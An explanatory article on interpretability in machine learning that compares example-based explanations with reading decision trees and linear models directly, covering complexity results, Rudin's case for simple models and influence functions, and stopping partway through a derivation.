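# Example-based explanations of machine learning models, compared with reading simple models directly

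## Two ways to understand a model: reading it and seeing examples

An example-based explanation uses data points, usually from the training data, to explain a machine learning model or one of its predictions. For example, when a bank's software turns down a loan application, the loan officer might see the files of a few similar past applicants. The officer gets a sense of how the software behaves without seeing how it works inside. The alternative is to use a model small enough for the officer to follow the whole calculation.

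Researchers use "interpretability" or "explainability" for both approaches, and they have never agreed on what the words mean. In *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow*, Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues (2025) tie interpretability to how a model reached a decision and explainability to why. They also note that the field still has no standard way to define or evaluate explainability. Other researchers use the two words interchangeably.

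### Trees, linear models and deep networks

A model here is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train the model, a computer runs the formula on past cases with known outcomes, measures how far off the outputs are, and changes the parameters to reduce the error. Prediction means running the trained formula on a new case.

Ana, an imaginary applicant, has debts equal to 45% of her income, two late payments, and accounts that are on average three years old. Real credit scores use inputs much like these. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trained its models with logistic regression, a kind of linear model, and gave interpretability as a reason.

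A decision tree is a branching series of tests. One branch might lead to refusal if an applicant's debt is above 40% of income and they have made more than one late payment. Ana's case follows a single path from the top of the tree to an end point, or leaf, and the officer can read the reasons for refusal from that path.

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A toy version for the bank, which approves any score above zero, could be:

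score = 2 − 4 × (debt ratio) − 0.5 × (late payments) + 0.1 × (account age in years)

For Ana that gives 2 − 1.8 − 1.0 + 0.3 = −0.5, a refusal. A reader can also work out by hand that with no late payments she would have scored 0.5 and got the loan.

A deep network also starts with weighted sums, but it computes many of them at once, applies a nonlinear step to each (such as replacing negative numbers with zero), and feeds the results into another layer of weighted sums. In symbols, $h_1 = \sigma(W_1x + b_1)$, then $h_2 = \sigma(W_2h_1 + b_2)$, and so on to the output, where $x$ is Ana's file, the $W$s and $b$s are parameters, and $\sigma$ is the nonlinear step. The intermediate values $h$ are the network's hidden activations. Every step is plain arithmetic, but a network can have millions or billions of parameters, and none of them has to represent anything like "the effect of a late payment".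 Some questions that are easy to answer for a tree are also computationally hard for a network.

### Three senses of transparency

What does it take, then, to count as having read a model? Lipton separates three things that people mean by transparency.

Simulatability is the strictest. It requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. Ana's formula meets this requirement easily, but no type of model is guaranteed to. On Lipton's account, a deep enough tree or a linear model with enough inputs can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A tree can also grow much faster than any one path through it. A full tree ten tests deep has 1,024 leaves, so an officer could follow Ana's ten tests in a minute and still not understand the tree as a whole.

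Ten years later, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by these senses, and it limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable. There is no specific protocol for measuring simulatability, according to *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020). Some earlier researchers measured how far people's estimates of a linear model's output were from the true output, while the paper's own survey used multiple-choice questions about what a formula would return.

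Decomposability is a weaker requirement. Each input, parameter and step must have its own intuitive meaning, as the −0.5 on late payments does. A model fails this requirement if its inputs are obscure. This happens with linear models more often than their reputation suggests, because they may need heavily engineered inputs to match a network that works on raw data. A reader can also understand the formula correctly and still draw a wrong conclusion from a weight. In Lipton's example, the weight that links vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has inputs for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

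Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, mathematicians can prove that training converges to a unique solution. Lipton saw no comparable guarantee for deep networks. Such a guarantee matters much more to the engineers who retrain the model on new data than to Ana.

### Explaining a model after the fact

The alternative to transparency is post-hoc explanation, which extracts further information from a model without changing it, so no predictive accuracy is lost. Lipton points out that humans are interpretable only in this sense. Doctors explain their decisions even though nobody can read their neurons, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision. Such explanations can reassure people without informing them. For example, college admissions officials attributed decisions to "leadership", which often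 disguised discrimination.

Feature attribution, the most familiar family of explanation methods, scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) lists several ways to compute these scores. Perturbation methods delete or mask one part of the input and measure how much the output changes. Gradient methods use calculus to find how sensitive the output is to each part. LIME fits a simple model to the network's behaviour near one input and uses that model's weights as the scores. Shapley methods, of which SHAP is the best known, average a part's marginal contribution over many combinations of the other parts. For images, researchers often show the scores as a heat map called a saliency map.

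*Example-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues, 2026) sorts explainability methods into model-based, feature-based and example-based families. A finer division makes it easier to see what each family leaves out.

| Family | What the user sees | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution (LIME, SHAP, saliency maps) | A score for each part of this input | How the parts combine; what happens for other inputs |
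| Simple surrogate model | A small tree or linear model that imitates the network | The network's own steps; the cases where the imitation fails |
| Rules | Conditions under which the output is nearly always the same | Why the pattern holds; behaviour outside the conditions |
| Counterfactuals | A nearby input with a different output | Most of the boundary between the two outputs |
| Examples | Other data points that stand in some relation to the input or the model | Which features made them relevant; the calculation |
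| Concepts | A nameable property, such as "has a trunk", that internal activations track | Whatever has no name; often, whether the output depends on it |
| Internal mechanisms | Some components of the network and their effect on the output | The components nobody has worked out yet |

The categories of explanation overlap. LIME is a surrogate model that people use to get attributions, and a counterfactual that is a real data point is also an example. Studying internal mechanisms is closest to reading a model directly, one piece of the network at a time.

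### Six kinds of example for one applicant

Suppose the bank uses a deep network that refuses Ana. Explaining the refusal with examples could mean at least six different things. The definitions below mostly follow *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of methods that draw their examples from the training data.

*Similar examples* are the past applicants closest to Ana, and which ones those are depends on how one measures closeness. If the software compares files input by input, the result describes the bank's records, not the network. In 1999, Rich Caruana and others proposed running every past applicant through the network, recording the hidden activations, and finding the files whose activations are nearest to Ana's. If $h$ gives the activations of the last hidden layer, the distance is $\lVert h(x) - h(x') \rVert$. This distance depends on the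 model, but the officer still has to guess what the neighbours have in common. Poché and colleagues give the example of two red, round objects, where a person assumes the colour matters but the model responds to the shape. In *EUCA* (2021), a framework for designing explanations for lay users, a similar example may have the same prediction as the query or a different one, so an officer who sees an approved neighbour next to a refused Ana may end up more confused than before.

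*Counterfactual examples* show what would have had to be different for the model to give another result. The bank might find the most similar past applicant whom the network approved, perhaps someone with Ana's debts but no late payments. A real file describes a possible person, but records are sparse, so the nearest approved applicant may differ from Ana in six ways. Software can generate an artificial file that differs in only one way, but that file may describe a person who could not exist.

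*Semi-factual examples* show how different Ana could have been and still be refused. The officer sees someone with a single late payment and older accounts whom the network also turned down. Psychologists have found that counterfactuals strengthen the causal link that people perceive, while semi-factuals weaken it. The output changes somewhere between the counterfactual and the semi-factual, though Poché and colleagues caution that a line between the two may cross the decision boundary several times.

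*Influential examples* are the training examples whose removal or reweighting would change the prediction, here the network's refusal of Ana. They may look nothing like Ana. Cases that the model fits badly tend to have more influence, so one could be a clerical error, such as a customer who repaid in full but was recorded as a defaulter. Removing each file in turn and retraining the network would find these examples directly, but this is far too slow, so researchers use influence functions, formulas that estimate the effect without retraining. Of the six kinds of example, this one involves the strongest claim about cause. Poché and colleagues also judge influential examples harder to interpret than examples that resemble the case being explained.

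*Prototypes* show what a typical refused applicant looks like, not Ana in particular. Kim, Rudin and Shah (2015), in *The Bayesian Case Model*, define a prototype as the actual observation that best represents a cluster, and their method also marks the few features that matter for that cluster. Many other methods pick prototypes without using a predictive model, so those prototypes are summaries of the data. *Criticisms* are examples that the prototypes represent badly, such as a self-employed applicant with irregular income and large savings. *SAMOSA* (2025), a paper on choosing which data to label, describes a 2016 pilot study by Been Kim and co-workers in which people classified most accurately when they saw prototypes and criticisms together.

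### Where the idea comes from

Explaining by example is older than deep learning and grew out of case-based reasoning, a branch of AI in which a program solves a new problem by retrieving a similar old one and reusing its solution. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a financial consultant who remembers a company in similar trouble and recommends refusing a loan. They trace the approach to Roger Schank's 1982 theory of how memory and reminding drive learning. They name Janet Kolodner's CYRUS as the first such system; it answered questions about the travels and meetings of US Secretary of State Cyrus Vance. Case-based reasoning also drew on Dedre Gentner's work on analogy and on the exemplar view of concepts, which holds that people know what a chair is from the chairs they have seen, without a definition.

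Leake (1996), in *CBR in Context*, cites psychological studies in which car mechanics, physicians and programming students all worked from remembered cases. Kim and colleagues add experienced fire-service decision makers, who match a new situation to a typical one where they know what usually works. Leake also argued, as others have since, that users may not understand or accept a system's rules and that a neural network can offer no explanation, whereas a real precedent is compelling.

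In a case-based system, the retrieved case produces the answer, so showing it to the user reveals the actual grounds. When researchers extended this approach to neural networks, they built twin systems, in which a network produces the answer and a separate search finds cases to show beside it. These cases are just as compelling, but they may have played no part in the decision. *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation* (Cunningham and Nugent, 2009) reports that even in the older case-based systems, simply supplying the nearest neighbour has shortcomings, and that its relevance may be unclear to the user.

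### Is it faithful, and does it help?

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what actually produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They also show why helping users does not prove that an explanation is faithful. If software highlighted random content words when the model was right and random punctuation when it was wrong, users would trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, but learn nothing true about the model's reasoning. The same could happen with loan files if the software showed sensible-looking neighbours for correct predictions and odd ones for mistakes.

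A small model that someone reads directly starts with an advantage, because the explanation is the calculation itself. Jacovi and Goldberg nonetheless want evidence for any claim of built-in interpretability. They cite attention weights, numbers inside a language network that set how much each word counts, which researchers had treated as an explanation until later work cast doubt on this. Because any explanation simplifies and so loses something, they would also judge how faithful it is for a particular model and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful or not.

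Whether an explanation helps people reach their goal is a separate question, which Sun calls utility. For the loan officer, the goal might be appropriate reliance, which means accepting the network's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Another possible goal is simulatability, in a wider sense than Lipton's, which is how well a person can predict the model's output for a given input by any means. Experimenters test this by showing people an input and an explanation, but not the model, and asking them what the model will output.

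That test can be too easy when the officer is given examples. An officer who sees five neighbours, all refused, will guess that the network refused Ana, and will be right without knowing how it weighs debt. In a harder version, the officer predicts the decision after the input changes. If Ana cut her debts to 30% of her income, the toy formula would give 2 − 1.2 − 1.0 + 0.3 = 0.1, and the loan would go through. An officer with the formula can calculate this, but one who has seen only the five refused neighbours would have to guess whether the network would approve her.

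## Theory: why trees and linear models can be read and deep networks cannot

A loan decision with only two inputs is small enough to work through by hand in three kinds of model. Ben, another imaginary applicant, has an income of 5 (in tens of thousands of dollars) and one missed payment. The bank's linear model approves any score of 4 or more:

score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments

Ben scores 10 − 3 = 7 and gets the loan. A second missed payment would lower his score to exactly 4, which is still enough, but a third would lower it to 1 and he would be refused. The weights also show how the model scores everyone else, because a missed payment lowers anyone's score by 3 points and an extra $15,000 of income always makes up for it.

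Suppose the bank instead uses a decision tree that refuses anyone with three or more missed payments and approves everyone else whose income is at least 3. The officer can follow Ben's path through the tree and see that he was approved because he had fewer than three missed payments and an income of at least 3. The tree refuses an applicant with four missed payments at the first test, whatever their income, whereas under the linear model an income of 8 would have been enough (16 − 12 = 4). Anyone who reads both models can see that they apply different lending policies.

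### The same loan in a small network

Now give the bank a neural network with one hidden layer of two units. It is a ReLU network, which means that its nonlinear step replaces negative numbers with zero:

h₁ = max(0, 2 × income − 3 × missed payments)

h₂ = max(0, income + missed payments − 7)

score = h₁ − 2 × h₂

With one missed payment Ben has h₁ = 7 and h₂ = 0, so he again scores 7. With three he has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, so he scores −1 and loses the loan, as he did under the linear model. But a missed payment no longer changes the score by a fixed amount. A unit is active when its value is above zero, and an inactive unit passes nothing on, so the effect of each input depends on which units are active.

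| Active units | Effect of one more unit of income | Effect of one more missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ only | +2 | −3 |
| h₁ and h₂ | 0 | −5 |
| h₂ only | −2 | −2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

An applicant with an income of 4 and four missed payments has only h₂ active and scores −2. If their income rises to 5, the score falls to −4. An officer who reads the network's weight of +2 on income will be right about how income affects Ben's score, but not this applicant's.

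For any one applicant, the officer can still work out which units are active and write down a linear formula, but it holds only until a change in the inputs switches a unit on or off. Two units allow four on/off patterns, and a hundred allow 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, though some may never occur. With more layers, the values in one layer also determine which units in the next are active.

### Which questions are hard to answer

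In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020), Barceló, Monet and colleagues tried to formalize and prove the common belief that trees and linear models are more interpretable than networks. They judge a type of model by how much computation it takes to answer questions about its outputs. To do this, they use complexity theory, which sorts problems by how the computation needed grows with the size of the input.

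P contains the problems that a computer can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. NP contains the yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, as with a filled-in sudoku, whether or not it can quickly find one. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all of NP. #P contains the problems of counting how many solutions an NP problem has. coNP contains the yes-or-no problems where a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and contains the problems that would be in NP if the computer could get the answer to any NP problem in a single step.

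The definition of "more interpretable" is always relative to a question. One class of models is strictly more interpretable than another if answering the question for the first class falls in some complexity class K₁, answering it for the second is hard for a class K₂, and K₁ is strictly smaller than K₂. Barceló and colleagues apply this to models with yes/no inputs and a yes/no output, and they ask three main questions:

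- Smallest change: can the output flip if at most *k* inputs change?
- Smallest sufficient reason: are there *k* or fewer inputs whose values guarantee the output, whatever the other inputs are?
- Counting completions: if some inputs are fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to a yes?

They also consider the easier task of checking whether a given set of inputs is a sufficient reason. The models are perceptrons (linear models with a cut-off), multilayer ReLU networks, and free binary decision diagrams. A free binary decision diagram is like a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and no path in it tests the same input twice. Every decision tree with yes/no tests that never repeats a test along a path is a free binary decision diagram.

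| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Count completions | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

The first row is the easiest to understand. Trees and perceptrons each allow a shortcut that doesn't work in a network. In a tree, the computer counts how many of the applicant's answers would have to change to reach each leaf, and picks the leaf with the opposite output that needs the fewest changes. In a perceptron, it ranks the inputs by how strongly each one supports the current output and flips them, strongest first, until the output changes.

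The proof for networks relies on a known hard problem called vertex cover. Given towns joined by roads, the problem is to place guards in as few towns as possible so that every road has a guard at one end or both. A small network can encode this problem with one input per town (1 for a guard, 0 for none) and one hidden unit per road. Each hidden unit computes max(0, 1 − a − b), where a and b are the inputs for the road's two towns, so it is zero only if at least one of them has a guard. The network outputs yes only when all the hidden units are zero. Starting from no guards, the smallest change that flips the output is the smallest set of guards that covers every road, so a fast way to explain every such network would also be a fast way to solve vertex cover.

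The result in the second row fits worst with the reputation of trees. Finding the fewest inputs that settle a decision is NP-complete in a large tree but easy for a perceptron. A path through a tree always gives a sufficient reason, but it may not be the smallest. If Ben's bank had tested income first and missed payments second, the tree would make the same decisions, but someone with an income of 5 and four missed payments would go through both tests before being refused, even though the missed payments alone are enough. A computer can quickly remove inputs from a path until none of the rest is redundant, but a different, smaller reason may still exist.

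Counting reverses the order, because it is easier for a tree than for a perceptron. For a tree, the computer adds up the possible applicants covered by the relevant leaves. With 20 yes/no inputs, a leaf that fixes three of them covers 2¹⁷ applicants. A perceptron has no such grouping, and exact counting is as hard for it as for a deep network in this classification. But Barceló and colleagues also show that counting for a perceptron becomes fast if the weights are small whole numbers, and that a fast approximation exists for perceptrons in general but, under standard assumptions, not for networks.

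All these separations depend on unproven conjectures, the best known being P ≠ NP. If P equalled NP, the differences in the first three rows would disappear, because all of those problems would be in P. The comparison of shallow and deep networks needs a more specialised conjecture. The ordinary classes do not separate the two, because the questions are already hard with a few layers. The paper uses a finer scale and limits the number of digits in the weights. Under these conditions, it shows that networks with 6 layers are strictly more interpretable than networks with 36 when the question is the smallest change.

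### Ensembles, additive models and rules

Later work has tested how far a model can move away from a single tree or linear formula before these questions become hard. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that combining the votes of a few linear models in an ensemble is enough. With two linear models, finding the smallest change is already NP-complete, and with five, finding the smallest sufficient reason is as hard as it is for a deep network. Intuitively, one model can check that a sum is at least some target while another checks that it is at most the target. Together they check whether the sum equals the target, and finding numbers that add up to an exact target is another classic hard problem.

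Explanations are easier to compute for ensembles of trees. If the number of trees is fixed and small, Bassan and colleagues can answer four of their five questions in polynomial time, all except finding the smallest sufficient reason. Making the individual trees tiny does not help if there are many of them. A few deep trees are therefore preferable to many shallow ones, at least for ease of computation.

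Generalised additive models lie between linear models and networks. They give each input its own curve and add up the results, so the first missed payment might lower a credit score slightly and later ones much more. Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025), in *Additive Models Explained*, found that the difficulty of computing an explanation depends on what values the inputs can take, unlike with trees or ordinary networks. If each input has a short list of possible values, a computer can try them all on each curve, and finding the smallest change and finding the smallest sufficient reason are both in P. With continuous inputs, both problems stay in P for smooth curves made of simple polynomials, but they become hard when each curve is a neural network or an ensemble of boosted trees, because even finding the lowest point of such a curve is hard.

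*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) gives a method for finding smallest sufficient reasons for models whose curves are small neural networks, even though the problem is hard in the worst case. The method uses a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output, to work out how much each input could weaken the decision, then sorts the inputs by that amount. It needs far fewer verifier calls than the same task on a general network. The paper also warns against reading such curves by eye, because people usually plot them from sampled points and can miss a sharp dip. On a credit dataset from FICO, a user reading the plots might conclude that one input settles an approval when a small change in either of two others could reverse it.

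These models leave out interactions, such as a missed payment that matters more at low income. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) reports that once a few inputs can interact within a term, finding the smallest sufficient reason becomes as hard as for a general network. The paper gives two ways around this. One is to keep the interactions sparse, with little overlap. The other is to ask for a stricter kind of reason, which must hold even if each term can use its own value for a shared input, as if Ben had no missed payments in one part of the formula and three in another. Such a reason is still sufficient but can be longer than necessary.

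Explanations are harder to compute for if-then rules than for trees, although rules look like the most readable format. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues, 2025) compares trees with decision sets (unordered rules plus a default) and decision lists (rules tried in order until one applies). For a single tree, a computer can quickly find an explanation with no redundant parts. Even this is hard for decision sets and lists, including when every rule is short, because rules can overlap in so many ways. It becomes manageable when there are few rules.

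The ranking can even flip when the question changes. Suppose a reason only has to preserve the output with, say, 95% probability. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) review a proof that finding such a reason for one prediction is NP-hard for decision trees, even if the only demand is that it contain no redundant inputs. They then prove that the corresponding problem for a model's behaviour averaged over a fixed dataset can be solved in polynomial time for any model, including deep networks.

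Some of this theory applies directly to example-based explanation. A smallest change that alters a model's output is a kind of counterfactual example. Artelt, Olsen and Tierney (2026) found in *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* that counterfactuals and semi-factuals are often hard to compute and, under certain assumptions, hard even to approximate. The difficulty comes from searching all possible inputs. A bank that only wants the nearest past applicant whom the network approved can avoid that search by running the network on its records and measuring the distances, which takes a single pass.

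### Hard for a computer, hard for a person

None of these results measures human understanding. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and offer their definition as something to compare with the folk wisdom about interpretable models. They also regard the focus on worst cases as a limitation. A problem can be NP-complete and still be easy on the models people actually build. With the two-input network above, for example, a computer could answer any question about Ben by trying every realistic combination of income and missed payments.

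A model can also be easy to analyze computationally but hard for a person to read. Smallest sufficient reasons are easy to compute for a perceptron with 10,000 inputs, but the perceptron fails Lipton's test of simulatability, and so does a huge tree. Even a model with few parts can be hard to read if the parts are complicated. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, points out that additive models with pairwise interactions count as "glass-box" models because users can plot every term, but in practice the plots are often so irregular that practitioners cannot check them against what they know. Koike therefore restricts every term to one simple bump shape.

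The complexity results explain why there is no general shortcut for reading a large network, and they support the idea that structure matters. Only experiments with people can show whether a particular tree is readable.

### The case for using simple models

The best-known argument for using small, readable models wherever the stakes are high is *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018). Rudin argues that if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it could replace the black box, and if it does not, it is wrong somewhere. When an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, users cannot tell which 10% of cases to distrust. An explanation may also reproduce the model's outputs from different inputs. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model to COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and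 their model depended on race. Rudin argues that COMPAS itself may not depend on race, beyond the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

The main comparison is between COMPAS and a complete model of three rules, produced by the CORELS algorithm and trained on data from Broward County, Florida. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Rudin reports that it does about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If clerks mistype 1% of those factors, more than half of all forms will contain an error. A judge can also see that the three rules leave out the seriousness of the current crime, and can consider it separately. COMPAS does not include it either, but many judges may not know that.

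This is good evidence against buying COMPAS but weaker evidence about deep networks. As Rudin acknowledges, experts designed COMPAS without machine learning, and its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Rudin's more relevant claim, based on earlier studies covering many types of crime, is that standard machine learning methods predict reoffending no better than simple models do.

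Small models also have to come from somewhere. Common tree-building methods choose one test at a time and, in Rudin's account, may end up with 200 conditions where five would be equally accurate. CORELS instead looks for the rule list that minimises

(fraction of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

With λ = 0.01, a rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be included. This search is computationally hard in general, though CORELS finished it in under a minute on the Florida data. The resulting model is easier to read but harder to train, and Rudin thinks the extra effort is worthwhile when someone could lose their freedom because of a flawed model. She proposes forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder proposal would require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable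 alternatives are.

### Asthma and pneumonia

The standard illustration of what reading a model can reveal is older than this debate. Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe a project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived.)

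A separate rule-learning system, trained on the same kind of data, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Using a model with this rule to decide whom to send home would have put asthmatics in danger.

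The team assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern. They knew several ways to fix it, such as retraining without the asthma input, but rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else they had learned. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The team used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but someone could see the negative weight and change it.

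Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with pairwise interactions on data from 14,199 pneumonia patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are ensembles of trees. A later talk abstract, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, reports that it performed as well as the best of the old networks. Its graphs showed the asthma effect and two suspicious patterns that the original project had missed: chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. An expert can delete or redraw any of these graphs without retraining the rest of the model.

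Examples might not have revealed this problem. A doctor who asked why the model rated an asthmatic as low-risk, and was shown similar past patients, would have seen asthmatics who survived. That would seem to confirm the rating, unless the files also mentioned intensive care and the doctor thought to ask about it. The graph is also limited, because it shows that the model treats asthma as protective but not why, and recognising the problem took medical knowledge.

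The same paper also shows that even an additive model gets read one case at a time when it has too many terms. Its second model, which predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days, has more than 4,000. The researchers looked at the six largest terms for each of three patients instead of trying to go through them all.

### How much accuracy do simple models cost?

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must trade off, but limits this claim to structured data with meaningful inputs, such as age or the number of missed payments. On a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Understanding the results helped the team find and correct errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models*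 (2020) cites a finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets.

Simple models do much worse in recent rankings. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for tabular (spreadsheet-like) data, scores methods with Elo ratings, as in chess. Its linear models scored between 856 and 919, while the best method, a tuned ensemble of neural networks, scored 1,569. On the usual Elo scale, a 650-point gap means that the higher-rated method wins about 98% of comparisons. *TabAbax* (2026) reports leaderboards in which networks pretrained for tabular data rank highest and linear models win less than 30% of comparisons.

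The two kinds of evidence are compatible, because a ranking reflects how often a method wins and not by how much. A method that always won by an AUC of 0.857 to 0.843 would have a very high Elo rating. Whether such a margin matters depends on the decision. Additive models are also readable, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) describes them as competitive with neural networks on tables, particularly small ones. Koike found that even the simplified version with bump-shaped terms matched standard additive models on six datasets. For a loan or parole decision, the burden of proof can reasonably fall on whoever wants to use a black box.

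That case is much harder to make for images and language. The inputs are pixels or fragments of words, and a weight on the 5,000th pixel means nothing, since a dog can appear anywhere in a photograph. A small tree over pixels would be inaccurate and unreadable. Nobody has a model that can hold a conversation and is also small enough for a person to follow. Rudin grants that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, where researchers hope to build some interpretability into the network, for instance by making it compare parts of an image with parts of training images.

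## Theory: writing a prediction in terms of training examples

A nearest-neighbour model makes predictions by looking up examples, so an explanation that shows those examples leaves out very little. Suppose the bank keeps all its past files, and when Ben applies, its software finds the five most similar customers and averages their outcomes. If four of the five repaid, the predicted chance that Ben will repay is 80%. With k neighbours, the formula is

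prediction = (1/k) × (sum of the outcomes of the k nearest training examples)

An officer with the five files can redo the whole calculation. *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity* (2026) treats this calculation as a special case of a kernel smoother, which averages all the training outcomes but gives more weight to some examples, usually the closer ones.

The files don't show how the software measures distance. Ben has an income of 5 (in tens of thousands of dollars) and one missed payment. Carla, a past customer who defaulted, had an income of 5.5 and three missed payments. David, who repaid, had an income of 8 and one missed payment. By ordinary straight-line distance, Ben is 2.06 from Carla and 3 from David, so a model with k = 1 predicts that he will default. If the bank records income in units of $20,000 instead, the distances become 2.02 and 1.5, and the model predicts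 that he will repay. A complete explanation must therefore include both the examples and the distance rule, which fits in one line when there are only two inputs.

### Linear models and trees as sums over examples

A linear model seems to work quite differently, since it keeps only its weights and has no use for the files after training. But *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) points out that nearest neighbours, linear regression and trees can all take the same form:

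$\hat{f}(x_0) = \sum_i s_i(x_0)\, y_i$

Here $y_i$ is the outcome, or label, of training example $i$, and $s_i(x_0)$ is the weight of that label in the prediction for input $x_0$. Statisticians call such models smoothers. In a nearest-neighbour model, the weight is $1/k$ for each of the $k$ nearest neighbours and zero for every other example.

A very small case shows how this works for linear regression. Take three training points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and fit the line y = wx by least squares, which means choosing the w that makes the sum of squared errors as small as possible. The solution is

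w = (sum of x × y) / (sum of x²) = (1 + 4 + 18) / (1 + 4 + 9) = 23/14 ≈ 1.643

At x = 2 the model predicts 3.286. Each training point supplies one term of the sum in the numerator, so the prediction splits exactly into 0.143 + 0.571 + 2.571.

It would be natural to conclude that all three points push the prediction up. To check, remove each point in turn and fit the line again:

| Point removed | Its share of the prediction | New prediction at x = 2 | Change |
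|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.143 | 3.385 | +0.099 |
| (2, 2) | 0.571 | 3.800 | +0.514 |
| (3, 6) | 2.571 | 2.000 | −1.286 |

The first two points have positive shares because their labels are above zero, but they lower the prediction. Both lie below the fitted line, so the line rises when they are removed. An example's share of the sum and the effect of removing it are therefore different quantities, even in a model with one parameter.

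Trees that predict by averaging also fit this form, because they give each input the mean outcome of the training examples in its leaf. *Why do Random Forests Work?* (2024) describes a complication: the weights $s_i$ in linear regression depend only on the inputs, whereas a tree also uses the labels to choose its tests. Averaging the outcomes of the customers in Ben's leaf gives his prediction, but it doesn't explain why the tree tests for three missed payments and not two. Changing one customer's outcome could change that test and put Ben in a different leaf.

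The sum can also become trivial. According to *A U-turn on Double Descent*, once a linear regression has at least as many parameters as training examples, its prediction for any training input gives that example's own label a weight of one and every other label a weight of zero. If the training examples were past customers, the explanation of a prediction for one of them would include only that customer.

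Predictions from deep networks can be written approximately in this form. *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020) argues that a network's parameters are in effect a superposition of its training examples, and that the network in effect compares a new input with those examples. Their similarity depends on how the network responded to both inputs as its parameters changed during training. *Is Supervised Learning Really That Different from Unsupervised?* (2025) computes such weights for networks, but they have no closed formula and must be built up at every training step. This takes a lot of time and storage, and the inputs to be explained must be specified during training.

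### Deriving the influence function

Refitting a line without one point is quick, but retraining a large network takes so long that researchers need a shortcut, the influence function. Statisticians had it by the 1970s and used it to find outliers in small regressions. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to modern machine learning.

The derivation needs three terms. The loss $L(z, \theta)$ measures how badly a model with parameters $\theta$ does on example $z$; in the three-point case it can be half the squared error. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists the slope of the loss for each parameter, which is how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. The Hessian $H$ is the table of second derivatives, which shows how each slope changes as each parameter changes, and so how sharply the loss curves. With one parameter, the gradient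 and the Hessian are single numbers.

1. Training finds the parameters $\hat\theta$ that minimise the average loss over $n$ examples, $R(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i L(z_i, \theta)$. At a minimum the slope is zero, so $\nabla R(\hat\theta) = 0$.
2. Give one example $z$ a little extra weight $\epsilon$. The new parameters $\theta_\epsilon$ minimise $R(\theta) + \epsilon L(z, \theta)$, so $\nabla R(\theta_\epsilon) + \epsilon \nabla L(z, \theta_\epsilon) = 0$.
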